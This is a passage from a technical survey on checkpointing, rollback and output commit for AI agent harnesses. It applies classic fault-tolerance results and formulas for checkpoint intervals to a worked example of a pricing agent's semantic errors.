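| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
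| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The first two columns follow from what each checkpoint covers. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own record consistently but leave out the files. Hermes and Cline include the files but can restore them to a different moment from the conversation. E2B saves files and memory together. Its zeros apply to state inside the sandbox, so a harness that kept the conversation elsewhere could still get out of sync with the sandbox.

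The other columns need more caution. The researchers attribute CrewAI's zero for external mismatch to its saving at the start of a task, but elsewhere in the paper they say that it saves when a task is complete. Unrecorded effects are rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks sent anything to an outside service. An agent that issues refunds would produce many more of them.

The figure for nondeterministic replay is the hardest to interpret. The agents counted a failure when a repeated action gave a different result that could affect the task. After a semantic error, the operator wants a different result, since the price agent should not misread the currency again. A different result does harm when something from the first attempt, such as an approval, still applies to it. The study's rate measures how often agents diverge after a rollback, which happens more often than the divergence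 does harm.

The systems saved checkpoints at different times, and the researchers do not present the rates as a ranking. The tests also used random checkpoints, whereas an operator would choose one from before a known error.

The study also found that the wording of the saved state can cause mismatches. Across all the runs, 1,357 expressions depended for their meaning on circumstances outside the checkpoint, most often "now" (222 occurrences) and "current state" (178). If the price agent's context lists a discount as valid "now" and the operator restores that context three days later, the agent may apply an expired discount. The researchers recommend recording the actual date, version or identifier instead.

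## Why saved state can preserve the error

A complete checkpoint whose parts were all saved at the same moment can still be useless, because it may already contain the error, or the program may make the same error again as soon as it resumes. In 2000, computer scientists worked out when this happens for ordinary programs, and much of their answer also applies to agents.

### Saving enough to hide a crash

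*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) examines whether an operating system can hide failures from users by restarting a failed program from its last checkpoint, without help from the program's developers. The paper uses "commit" to mean saving a checkpoint. It first considers crashes that stop a program without damaging its data.

Suppose a program flips a coin and prints the result. It prints "heads", crashes, restarts from a checkpoint taken before the flip, and prints "tails". A correct run could print either result, but not both. Lowell and colleagues call a recovery consistent only if a run without any failure could have shown the user the same output, apart from repeats.

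The trouble comes from unpredictable events, such as reading the clock or receiving a message, which may turn out differently the second time. The Save-work rule therefore requires a program to save every unpredictable event before it produces any visible output that depends on it. Where several programs cooperate, it must also do so before any of them saves a state that depends on the event. The program can save a checkpoint after the event, or log the result and read it back when it reruns. With checkpoints kept in crash-proof memory, following the rule slowed the test programs by at most 12%.

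### Losing enough to escape a bug

A bug is harder to recover from than a power cut because the program may keep running with damaged data before it stops. In Lowell and colleagues' example, an unpredictable event leads a program to clear a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) and continue past its end, erasing a pointer (the stored address of some other data). The program crashes later, when it follows the pointer.

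Suppose the unpredictable event is the order in which two messages arrive. If the system saved a checkpoint after the program wiped out the pointer, the restored program has no pointer and crashes again. If it saved one after the messages arrived but before the program cleared the buffer, the pointer is intact, but the program will wipe it out again when it clears the buffer. Only a checkpoint from before the messages arrived can avoid the crash, because the messages may arrive in the other order next time.

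This works only if the event can turn out differently. Lowell and colleagues call an event transient if it may well do so, as with the order of messages or the exact time, and fixed if it will probably turn out the same, as with what a user types or whether the disk is full.

A dangerous path is a stretch of execution from which the program cannot count on avoiding the crash. To find it, one works backward from the crash. A step is on the path if every possible next step is on it. A step is also on the path if one possible next step is on it and is a fixed event, because the program can't rely on a better result. Traced backward, the path stops at a transient event that could still have led to a safe outcome. In the example, the path begins when the messages arrive, before the program has made any error.

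The Lose-work rule is never to save a checkpoint on a dangerous path, but some bugs make this impossible. For example, an old version of the Apache web server crashed whenever a web address was too long. With a bug like this, the dangerous path can reach back to the program's starting state, and every restart returns to that state.

### Why the two rules conflict

Suppose the program in the buffer example also shows the user a line of text after the messages arrive but before it crashes. The text depends on the order of arrival, so under Save-work the program must save that order before showing the text. But the order of arrival led to the bug, and nothing transient happens between the arrival and the crash. Everything after the arrival is therefore on the dangerous path, where Lose-work forbids saving.

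Saving before the messages arrive would satisfy Lose-work, but the rerun might then show the user something that contradicts the first text. Logging only the order of arrival doesn't help either, because the rerun would read the log and take the same path to the crash.

The program can follow both rules if it crashes before showing any output, or if a transient event after the output could still prevent the crash. It cannot follow both once it has shown output on a dangerous path.

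### How often programs save the fault

Lowell and colleagues planted bugs in a text editor and in the Postgres database. They used seven kinds of fault, such as flipped bits in memory, deleted instructions and loops that ran one step too far, and collected about 50 crashes from each kind in each program. The recovery system saved a checkpoint before every visible output. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, it saved one after the fault took effect but before the crash. They then switched the fault off and tried to recover every run. Recovery succeeded in exactly the runs that had no such checkpoint.

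Their best-known figure, that the two rules conflict in more than 90% of application failures, combines this measurement with data on other software. Among the bugs developers had logged for Apache, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, only 5 to 15% depended on a transient event. The others occurred every time, so their dangerous paths began at the start. Even if 15% of crashes depended on a transient event and 65% of those had no bad checkpoint, recovery could succeed in only about 10% of all crashes.

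Lowell and colleagues attribute the other 90% to programs that break Lose-work by following Save-work. But by their own numbers, 85 of every 100 crashes come from bugs that would crash the program again after a restart even if it had never saved anything, and only about five come from a badly timed checkpoint. They also call it "somewhat questionable" to apply other programs' bug statistics to these two.

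Faults in the operating system prevented recovery much less often, after 15% of the crashes they caused for the editor and 3% for the database. The operating system usually stopped before it damaged the program's data.

In 2002 two of the three researchers compared ways of saving state in the same two programs and a spreadsheet. For each program they collected 400 runs in which a planted fault caused a crash or a wrong result. The table shows the share of these runs in which each method saved damaged data, and the share that ended with a wrong result and no crash.

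| Program | The program's own saving | Whole state, saved at the same moments | Whole state, saved before every visible output | Wrong result without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 19% | 27% | 41% | 9% |
| Database | 1% | 11% | 34% | 6% |
| Spreadsheet | 1% | 3% | 27% | 22% |

Saving more of the state did some harm, and saving it more often did greater harm. The database's own method worked well because the program checks its data carefully and saves only after completing a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

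In these experiments the system always restarted from its latest saved state. An agent system that keeps older checkpoints can go back past the damaged ones, so frequent saving doesn't have to prevent recovery. The two rules still conflict, because the user has already seen the program's output since the older checkpoint, but the operator can wait until after the failure to decide which rule to break.

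### Durable execution

Many companies now run agents on software that follows Save-work very thoroughly. In durable execution, the software records the result of every step in a log. After a crash it reruns the program, but returns the recorded results for completed steps instead of carrying them out again, and continues live from the first unfinished one. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, contrasts this with the checkpoints of agent frameworks. If a tool calls a service, sends an email and then crashes before writing to a database, a framework that saves only between tools repeats all three actions, while durable execution repeats only the third. (Van Dongen was writing for Restate, a company that makes durable execution software.)

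Developers used durable execution for payments and orders before they used it for agents. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) points out that durable execution assumes a developer has laid out the steps in advance and written a compensating action for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Recording the model's replies still works, because replaying them leads the agent through the same steps.

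Suppose the price agent's computer crashes at step 20, after the agent has lowered 100 prices. With durable execution, the harness reuses the model's saved replies from steps 1 to 19, including the step 4 reply that misread the currency, and carries on. If it asked the model again at step 4, the model might read the currency correctly and calculate the remaining prices from different costs. The shop would then have 100 prices based on one currency and 200 based on another.

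The same log hinders the operator who wants to recover from the wrong currency itself. The model's reply at step 4 was the only event that might have turned out differently, and recording it fixed the outcome. If the operator restarts the run from its log, the agent is certain to misread the currency again. Lowell and colleagues had already observed that recovery systems which record every unpredictable event guarantee that a program cannot escape its bugs.

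The operator therefore has to discard part of the log. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* recommends forking, which means copying the log up to the bad step, changing that step and running the agent live from there. DBOS, which also makes durable execution software, presents this mainly as a way to debug agents. The operator still has to restore the 300 prices separately.

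Even a fork may return the old reply. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model reply under a code calculated from the entire request, including the instructions, the messages and the list of tools. If an operator forks the run just before step 4 and leaves the request unchanged, the system returns the stored reply instead of calling the model. Changing a word of the instructions changes the code, so the old reply no longer matches.

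A recorded result, like the contents of a checkpoint, can also go out of date. In an example from van Dongen, an agent receives a fraud score of 10 out of 10 for a payment and then pauses for several days. Meanwhile the developers change the scale's maximum to 100, so when the agent resumes, it treats the payment as safe.

### When a second attempt repeats the error

Once the operator has discarded the recorded reply, the result depends on why the model went wrong. Suppose the supplier's list states its prices in pounds, and the model usually reads such lists correctly but by chance took these prices for dollars. If the operator restores the checkpoint from after step 3, the model will probably get the currency right when it reads the list again.

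Now suppose the list is headed "USD", left over from an old template, although the supplier charges in pounds. The model reads the heading correctly and gets the wrong costs every time. An ambiguous instruction can have the same effect, such as one to use the supplier's usual currency when the supplier has billed in both. The state after step 3 contains no error, so it passes any test of its contents, but it is on a dangerous path. It is like the checkpoint in the buffer example, where the pointer is still intact but the program is about to destroy it.

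The misleading information can also be something the agent read earlier. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps using an old description of a database after someone renames its columns, and gets wrong results without any error message. Restoring any checkpoint that contains the old description leads to the same queries.

Most model errors are probably partly random and partly due to a fixed cause. If the model misreads a confusing list nine times out of ten, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three new attempts all fail. Such a step could still count as safe to return to under Lowell and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a better result be possible. An operator also needs to know how likely a better result is.

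Some evidence that models repeat their errors comes from short factual questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked a model the same question 15 more times after a wrong answer and counted how often all 15 new answers had the same meaning as the first. These repeated errors were about as common in large models as in small ones, or slightly more common, while errors that varied were much rarer in large models. A different model may do better on a second attempt. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always repeated its error.

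Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also makes errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two models with reasoning on and off, using five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of hard science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time, up from 65%, though each question had only three wrong options. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so they needed a second attempt less often, but that attempt was less likely to differ from the first.

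Agents often repeat their failures when rerun. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 536 failed runs on web tasks by three systems of cooperating agents. All three systems used the same model at temperature 0, the setting at which its choices vary least. Rerunning a task from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded replies up to the failing step and then continuing live reproduced it 81% of the time. Up to three full reruns produced a correct result for only 6.9% of the failures.

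In one of these successes, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They never obtained the weather data, guessed 30% from general knowledge and were right. The low success rate also reflects how hard the tasks were, since the systems had failed 536 of their first 600 runs. Chance also caused failures. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once.

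### Errors without a crash

Lowell and colleagues assume that a program detects its fault and stops before it produces wrong output, but 7 to 9% of their own programs' runs finished with wrong output and no crash. Agents usually fail this way. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72 ended with a wrong output and the other 23 without an answer.

Without a crash to work backward from, nobody knows during the run that the agent is on a dangerous path. Save-work keeps a recovered program consistent with what users have already seen, which is less useful when what they saw was wrong. The price agent has emailed 60 customers about wrong prices, and the only state consistent with those emails is one in which the wrong prices apply. An operator who finds the error will usually break Save-work by returning the agent to a state from before step 4, then correct the emails. If the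 harness holds the emails back until the costs have passed a check, no customer sees anything while the agent is on the dangerous path, and the two rules no longer conflict.

The analogy's other limit favours the agent. Lowell and colleagues studied recovery without outside help, in which the restarted program is unchanged and can recover only by chance. They concluded that recovering from bugs needs help from the application, so for an ordinary program someone has to write code. An operator can instead give an agent a sentence such as "the supplier charges in pounds, whatever the heading says", and the misleading list then no longer leads to the same error.

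In *AgentRewind*, rollback helped when the agent had such information and did harm otherwise. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks when it had to continue from its mistakes. It completed 87.8% when it could return to an earlier checkpoint and received a note on the abandoned attempt, but only 51.2% when it could return without a note. The agents wrote the notes themselves, but after each failed submission they learned from the test environment which requirement they had missed. The price agent got no such feedback until a customer wrote at step 40.

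General criticism seems to help much less. Luan and colleagues asked agents to look for possible mistakes in their failed answer and then start again, up to three times, which repaired 4.3% of the failures. Advice from a separate critic repaired 3.7%. Both did worse than the plain reruns. A single restart near the suspicious step, with an instruction about the particular problem there, repaired 20.2%. A single restart at a random step without such an instruction repaired 3.7%, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the choice of step.

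## How often to checkpoint and how many checkpoints to keep

The operator can return the price agent to a state before step 4 only if the harness saved one and has not deleted it. Saving takes time and storage, so someone has to choose how often to save and how many checkpoints to keep. In the 1970s, researchers worked out the best interval between checkpoints for recovering from crashes. Errors found late hardly change that interval, but they require keeping checkpoints for much longer.

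### The best interval

Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and infrequent ones waste time on redoing lost work. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between errors and *T* the time between checkpoints. The system spends a fraction *C*/*T* of its time saving. An error strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints and so costs *T*/2 of work, once in every *M*. The total fraction wasted is

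*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

A longer interval makes the saving term smaller and the redoing term larger. Their sum is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, which gives *T* = √(2*CM*). At this interval the system spends as much time saving as redoing work.

Young published this formula in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. He applied it to an IBM computer on which a job failed about every 14.7 hours and a checkpoint took 15 seconds, and got an interval of 21 minutes. Decades later, El-Sayed and Schroeder found in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice* that large computing centres still used rules of thumb such as saving once an hour. They tested the formula on the failure logs of 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which covered 23,600 failures over nearly a decade. In most cases, the formula's interval wasted an amount of time within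 2% of what the best fixed interval would have wasted.

Suppose an agent takes 2 seconds to save a checkpoint and makes an error every 200 steps of 30 seconds, or every 6,000 seconds. The formula gives √(2 × 2 × 6,000) ≈ 155 seconds of work between checkpoints, or 157 seconds including the save. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then take up 2.6% of the agent's time.

*Checkpointing à la Young/Daly* points out that the formula was meant for programs that can be interrupted at any time. A harness can usually save an agent only between steps, so here it would save after every fifth step. Rounding adds almost no waste, because waste changes slowly near its minimum. If *M* is wrong by a factor of two, the interval is wrong by a factor of 1.41, and the waste rises by 6%. El-Sayed and Schroeder measured a rise of 5 to 10% in their logs.

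This tolerance is useful because an operator rarely knows an agent's *M*. Undetected errors don't appear in any log. If only one error in four is found, the operator's estimate of *M* is four times too high and the interval is twice as long as it should be. The waste is then 25% above its minimum, or 3.2% of the agent's time instead of 2.6%.

### Why latency leaves the interval alone

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure more or less when it happens. Aupy and colleagues showed that Young's interval is still the best one however late failures are noticed. This corrected a 2013 paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien, which had concluded that detection latency makes the best interval longer and added the average latency *L* to *M* in its formula.

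When someone finds an error, the agent loses the work it did after the error and the work between the last good checkpoint and the error. Checkpoint spacing affects only the second loss. The delay in finding the error adds the same loss at any spacing, as a longer repair time would.

The mathematics is short if errors and latencies are exponentially distributed, which means, for errors, that one is equally likely in any minute, however long ago the last one was. If restoring takes no time, the expected time to complete an amount of work *w* and save it is

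(*M* + *L*)(e^((*w* + *C*)/*M*) − 1).

The latency appears only in the factor at the front, so it lengthens the whole job by the same proportion for every choice of *w* and doesn't change the best *w*. For other distributions, Aupy and colleagues proved the result only for latencies much shorter than the time between errors. An agent whose errors go unnoticed for weeks may not meet that condition.

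For the agent above, with an average latency of 1,800 seconds, the formula of Lu, Zheng and Chien gives an interval of 179 seconds instead of 157, but the two waste almost the same amount of time. The latency itself wastes far more. An hour of useful work takes the agent 80 minutes, compared with less than 62 if someone found every error immediately, and changing the interval can't recover the other 18 minutes.

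### How many checkpoints to keep

Latency does determine whether a good checkpoint still exists. Suppose the harness keeps the latest *k* checkpoints and deletes older ones. When someone finds an error, the oldest checkpoint is at least (*k* − 1)*T* old. If the error is older still, every checkpoint contains it, and the agent has to start again from the beginning. Aupy and colleagues show that, with exponential latency, the chance of this for any one detected error is at most

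e^(−(*k* − 1)*T*/*L*).

With 20 checkpoints, the default limit in Hermes, the example agent can go back at least 19 × 157 = 2,983 seconds, or about 50 minutes. The bound is then e^(−2,983/1,800), or about 19%. To get it below 1%, the checkpoints have to reach back 1,800 × ln 100 ≈ 8,290 seconds, which takes 53 intervals and so 54 checkpoints.

The risk of losing all the work grows with the length of the job. Let *f* be the chance that an error strikes during one period and *l* the chance that the error is older than every checkpoint. After an ordinary rollback the agent repeats the period and faces the same risk again, so the chance of losing everything in one period is *p* = *fl*/(1 − *f*(1 − *l*)), and over *n* periods it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The example agent goes through 186 periods in eight hours of work, with about five errors. Its chance of having to start again at least once is up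 to 61% with 20 checkpoints and about 5% with 54.

Making checkpoints faster can increase this risk. Aupy and colleagues considered a supercomputer with an error every 8.76 hours, an average latency of 17.5 minutes and room for three checkpoints. When a checkpoint took 10 minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing a ten-day job was 1 in 2,617. When a checkpoint took one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes and waste fell from 23% to under 10%, but the risk rose to one in two. The risk rose because the three checkpoints covered a much shorter period while the latency stayed the same.

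If the agent's harness uses a system as fast as DeltaBox, which needs about 11 milliseconds per checkpoint, Young's formula gives an interval of 11 seconds. That is less than one step, so the harness saves after every step. Twenty checkpoints then reach back only 570 seconds, and up to 73% of detected errors occurred before the oldest one. Bringing that share below 1% would take 278 checkpoints.

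### Spacing older checkpoints further apart

If the number of checkpoints is fixed, the harness can save less often. Aupy and colleagues recommend Young's interval if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise the shortest interval that makes it acceptable. On the supercomputer with one-minute checkpoints, reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 requires an interval of 6,650 seconds and raises the waste to 15%. The example agent would have to save every 437 seconds instead of every 157.

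They also suggest that later research look at keeping some older checkpoints as well as the latest ones. For example, the harness could keep saving every 157 seconds but delete old checkpoints in stages. It would number the checkpoints in order and keep the latest eight. Going further back, it would keep the latest four with even numbers, then the latest four whose numbers are multiples of 4, and then the latest four whose numbers are multiples of 8. This keeps 20 checkpoints, and the gap between checkpoints doubles from one group to the next.

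The table compares the options for the example agent. The last column is the share of the agent's time spent on saving and on redoing work from before the error, excluding the latency and any restarts from the beginning.

| Checkpoints kept | Spacing | Reach back at least | Chance that a detected error predates them all | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Every 157 s | 50 minutes | Up to 19% | 2.6% |
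| 54 | Every 157 s | 2 h 19 min | Under 1% | 2.6% |
| 20 | Every 437 s | 2 h 18 min | Under 1% | 4.1% |
| 20 | Every 157 s, with doubling gaps | 2 h 26 min | Under 1% | About 4% |

With doubling gaps, the agent redoes about 100 more seconds of work per error, because the last good checkpoint is often further from the error. For this agent, the total is about the same as with a checkpoint every 437 seconds.

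The doubling gaps work much better when detection latency is long or unknown. Every four additional checkpoints double the time covered, so 48 checkpoints always reach back at least 13 days, while keeping every checkpoint for that long would take more than 7,000. However, the oldest checkpoints are almost two days apart, so an operator who restores one may lose nearly two days of correct work, and the agent may resend the emails from those two days.

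### Checking before saving

The harness can also check the state just before each save. If the check never misses an error, every checkpoint is good and the harness needs to keep only one. When a check fails, the agent goes back to the previous checkpoint.

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, give the best interval in this case as √(*M*(*V* + *C*)), where *V* is the time the check takes and *C* is the time the checkpoint takes. The factor of 2 disappears because the system finds an error only at the end of a period, so it loses the whole period rather than, on average, half of it.

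If checking the example agent takes 10 seconds, the best checkpoint interval is √(6,000 × 12) ≈ 268 seconds, and checking, saving and redoing work waste 8.9% of its time. An hour of useful work then takes about 65 minutes instead of 80, because no error goes undetected for longer than one interval.

When a checkpoint takes much longer than a check, checking several times per checkpoint saves time, because the system finds an error sooner and stops building on it. With *k* evenly spaced checks per checkpoint period, the system loses on average (*k* + 1)/(2*k*) of a period per error, instead of the whole period. If errors are rare, the best *k* is about √(*C*/*V*), where *C* is the time a checkpoint takes and *V* is the time a check takes. For a ten-minute checkpoint and a 20-second check, that is five or six.

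Agents are usually in the opposite position, since saving a sandbox takes a second or two and a useful check may take much longer, so the harness can save several times per check. When a check fails, it has to search the saved states for the last good one. Aupy and colleagues found that this helps only a little. Even with a 100-second check and a 6-second checkpoint, the best pattern had three checkpoints per check, and the checks still accounted for most of the waste. For the example agent, saving twice per check reduces the waste from 8.9% to 8.4%.

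### Checks that miss errors

No known check finds every semantic error. After step 4, the price agent's mistake exists only in its context, so a check of the price database passes. If the harness keeps one checkpoint and overwrites it after each successful check, it replaces the last good state with a bad one. A harness with an imperfect check therefore has to keep older checkpoints.

Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) calculated how many checkpoints a system must keep in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*. They assume that an error becomes easier to detect as it spreads, and that the check is certain to find it by its *D*th step, counting the step where it happened as the first. If the system checks and saves every *m* steps, it must keep at least (*D* − 1)/*m* checkpoints, rounded up, plus one. When a check fails, the system goes back to the oldest checkpoint,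 since that is the only one certain to be good.

Suppose a check of the price database always finds an error within 40 steps, counting the step where the error occurs, and the harness saves a checkpoint every ten steps. The harness needs five checkpoints (39/10 rounded up, plus one). An alarm can send the agent back as many as 50 steps, even if the error happened in the last ten. In simulations with rare errors, keeping only two checkpoints, far apart, was fastest.

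The assumption that a check is certain to find the error by a known step is weak for agents. Hu and colleagues found that in more than half of their failed runs, the error became evident only at the last step. Benoit and colleagues also assume that once an error becomes detectable, it stays detectable, but an agent's errors can cancel each other out for a while.

A quick check that misses many errors can still be useful between thorough ones. Cavelan, Raina and colleagues studied such checks for supercomputers in *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (2015). Bautista-Gomez and colleagues extended the analysis to several kinds of check with different running times and error rates. In their analysis, a quick check that takes time *v* and finds a share *r* of errors is worth using if *r*/(2 − *r*) is more than about twice *v*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is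 the time the thorough check takes and *C* is the time to save a checkpoint.

Suppose a thorough check of the example agent takes 60 seconds, and a quick one takes 2 seconds and finds half the errors. The two numbers are 0.33 and 0.03, so the quick check easily qualifies. The best pattern has six quick checks before each thorough one, which cuts waste from 20.3% to 18.1%. The gain is modest because the agent still needs the thorough check before it can trust a checkpoint.

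### False alarms and repeated mistakes

Missed errors are easier to tolerate than false alarms. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues proved that, if errors are rare, the best pattern never includes a partial check that raises false alarms at a constant rate. Each false alarm makes the system discard good work, and false alarms are just as frequent when real errors are rare.

Checks by language models raise many false alarms. If a check before each save raised them as often as Kraishan's agents did (26.8%), and the harness rolled back every time, the agent would need on average 1/0.732 ≈ 1.37 attempts per period. That is 37% more work, which is more than the extra work the latency causes the example agent without any checks. The harness would do better to run a second, more careful check after an alarm, and to roll back only if that check also raises one.

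The analysis also assumes that the checks are independent. If each check finds 58.8% of errors, as Kraishan's agents did with wrong values, three independent checks miss only 7%. This is probably too optimistic for agents, because a model that accepts the "USD" heading on a supplier's list may well accept it every time it checks the costs.

The only general-purpose alternative to a check is to do the work more than once, and it has the same problem. Benoit and colleagues describe a scheme that repeats each segment until two attempts give the same result, then accepts that result as correct. It assumes that two faulty attempts almost never agree, which is reasonable for randomly flipped bits. But language models often make the same mistake twice, as they did in Althoubi's experiment. Two price agents that read the same misleading heading would agree on the wrong costs, and the shop would have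 paid for both runs.

### Research on checkpoint timing for agents

*AgentRewind* saves a checkpoint at every decision the model makes, so there is no need to work out when to save. It also saves a description of what happened between checkpoints, which the agent can use to choose which one to return to. This works well if saving takes few resources and the run is short enough to keep everything.

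*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the timing of checkpoints as the agent works. It describes a system for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many attempts at a task. The system saves the agent's environment while the model is writing its next reply, when the environment is idle. If the reply is short, the save may still be running when it ends, which delays the agent's next action. The system therefore estimates this delay and saves only if the save is likely to avoid more redone work than that. In Young's formula, *C* is then the delay the agent experiences, which may be close to zero.

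Belayer deals only with failures that the system detects when they happen, such as a crashed container. Zhou and colleagues exclude silent errors and effects outside the container.

In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) tested the assumption behind Young's formula that redoing lost work takes as long as doing it the first time. They gave a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 12 software tasks and divided each run into three or four large steps. Then they simulated a crash and had the agent recover twice from the same point, once from a checkpoint saved there and once without it. They collected 106 recoveries this way.

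The first checkpoint in a run protected an average of 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100.0 seconds during recovery, net of the 4.4 seconds it took to make. A second checkpoint, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved no measurable time (−1.1 seconds, with a margin of error of about 9 seconds). Akewar and Ranjan explain that a recovering agent works out the rest of the task afresh instead of replaying its old steps, so the remaining work can take more or less time than it did before.

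Young's formula can allow for this. If redoing work takes only a fraction *g* of the original time, the term for redone work becomes *gT*/(2*M*) and the best interval becomes √(2*CM*/*g*). With *g* at 0.64, the figure for the first checkpoint, the interval is 25% longer, or about 194 seconds of work for the example agent. As *g* approaches zero, the interval grows without limit, and further checkpoints are not worth making.

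Akewar and Ranjan's study was a small pilot of one agent on short tasks, and almost three quarters of the work was in the first step. They recommend saving at the first safe opportunity and not ranking later opportunities until a task is known to have more than one step that takes a lot of work. They do not claim that later checkpoints are useless in long runs. They studied crashes, after which the newest checkpoint is good. When someone finds a semantic error late, a checkpoint that would save no work after a crash may be the only one from before the error.

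The agent's ratings of importance were a poor guide to which checkpoints saved the most time. Among first checkpoints, time saved correlated strongly with the number of tool calls the agent had made (0.85) but negatively with the importance the agent assigned to each step (−0.58). With only ten tasks, the negative correlation could be due to chance.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) varies the timing of the checks instead. A separate reviewer examines the run at intervals, even if the agent has not noticed a problem. If the run looks doubtful but doesn't need a rollback, the reviewer can let the agent continue and mark the case as urgent, so that the next review comes sooner. If the reviewer recommends a rollback, the system first chooses a stretch of the run and then a checkpoint within it, taking into account how often the agent has already gone back to each one without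 success.

### When errors cluster

All these formulas treat errors as random events at a steady rate. Young doubted this and observed that failures often come in bunches, because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause.

Young's interval was still close to the best on the Los Alamos supercomputers, even though their failures were strongly clustered. On some systems, a failure was 3.7 times as likely as usual in the week after a network failure. El-Sayed and Schroeder also tried predicting the next failure from the pattern of earlier ones and adjusting the interval to match, but this reduced the waste by only about 4% on average.

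Agents' errors can also cluster because a rolled-back agent often repeats its mistake. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, full reruns led to the same error 68% of the time. If every rollback had the same repeat rate, each error would happen about three times on average before the agent got past it. That would roughly triple the error rate and cut the example agent's best interval from 157 to about 90 seconds.

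A shorter checkpoint interval wouldn't help much, though. With an average detection latency of 1,800 seconds, a repeated error goes unnoticed for another half hour on average. An operator who knows what went wrong can write a check for that particular error and run it as soon as the agent passes the same point again. For example, if the agent misreads the currency again, the check finds the error at step 4 instead of step 40.

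### When delay becomes more expensive

The analysis also measures every loss in time, which assumes that the agent can repair any damage by working longer. Working longer would not repair the damage from the price agent's 12 refunds and 60 emails, which averaged four external effects a minute.

This makes frequent checks more valuable, but it doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints when there are no checks, because the emails go out between the error and its discovery, wherever the checkpoints lie. Suppose each second of work after an error is as bad as *h* seconds of redone work. On average, the agent has to redo half an interval of correct work and does another half interval of work after the error, which counts *h* times as much. The best interval between checks becomes √(2*M*(*V* + *C*)/(1 + *h*)). When *h* is 1, this is the earlier formula. When *h* is 7, the interval is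 half as long, which for the example agent means a check every 134 seconds instead of 268.

A shorter interval reduces the number of external effects but not to zero. With a perfect check every 268 seconds, an error lasts 134 seconds on average, and in that time an agent as busy as the price agent would send about nine refunds and emails. With a check every 134 seconds, it would send four or five. To prevent them all, the harness would have to hold each refund or email until a check has passed.

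## Holding back actions that cannot be recalled: the output commit problem

Systems have long held back output that they cannot recall. Elnozahy and colleagues give two examples of the outside world: a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has paid out. They model the outside world as a single special program that never fails, never rolls back and takes no part in recovery. The output commit problem is deciding when a system may release output to that world. Researchers have solved it for crashes, but their solution does not stop the price agent's refunds and emails.

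### Sending only from a recoverable state

Suppose a cash machine pays out £50 and crashes before it has written the withdrawal to durable storage. When it restarts, the £50 is still in the customer's account. The Save-work rule requires a system to make the state behind an output recoverable before sending that output, so the machine must store the withdrawal before it pays. The system also saves each input before working on it, because the outside world may be unable to repeat the input.

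Committing output takes longer when several computers cooperate, because one computer's output may depend on messages from the others. Elnozahy and colleagues compare the delays under different methods. Computers that save joint checkpoints must complete one before any of them can send output. In pessimistic logging, each computer stores every unpredictable event before acting on it, so it can send output at any time but runs more slowly throughout. In optimistic logging, each computer stores events in the background and may have to ask others to store theirs before it sends output. *Manetho*, by Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel, avoids this coordination by having each program attach to its messages a graph of the events that led to them. A program then already has the history its output depends on and only has to save that graph before sending.

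For a harness that runs one agent, the rule costs little, and durable execution already follows it.

### Why a recoverable state is not enough

Suppose the price agent issues its first refund at step 12. The harness has saved every reply up to that point, so it can restore the exact state from which the refund was sent, including the wrong currency. The refund therefore satisfies the rule for crashes, even though it is a mistake.

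Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel put the rule slightly differently, requiring the system to ensure that it will never roll back the state that sent the message. For crashes the two versions are equivalent, because the system rolls back only when it has lost state. After a semantic error, the operator deliberately rolls back a system that has lost nothing. To release an email safely, the harness would need a guarantee that nobody will later want to undo the state that produced it, and saving that state more carefully doesn't show whether it is correct.

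The harness can instead buffer the email, holding it while an error might still be found. A gated action is one that the harness holds until a condition is met, such as a set time passing, a check succeeding, or a person approving the action.

### What a fixed delay catches

A delay catches only the errors that someone finds during it. Suppose detection latency is exponentially distributed with mean *L*, and the harness holds every email for a time *h*. If nobody has found the error when the agent writes the email, the chance that someone finds it during the hold is

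1 − e^(−*h*/*L*).

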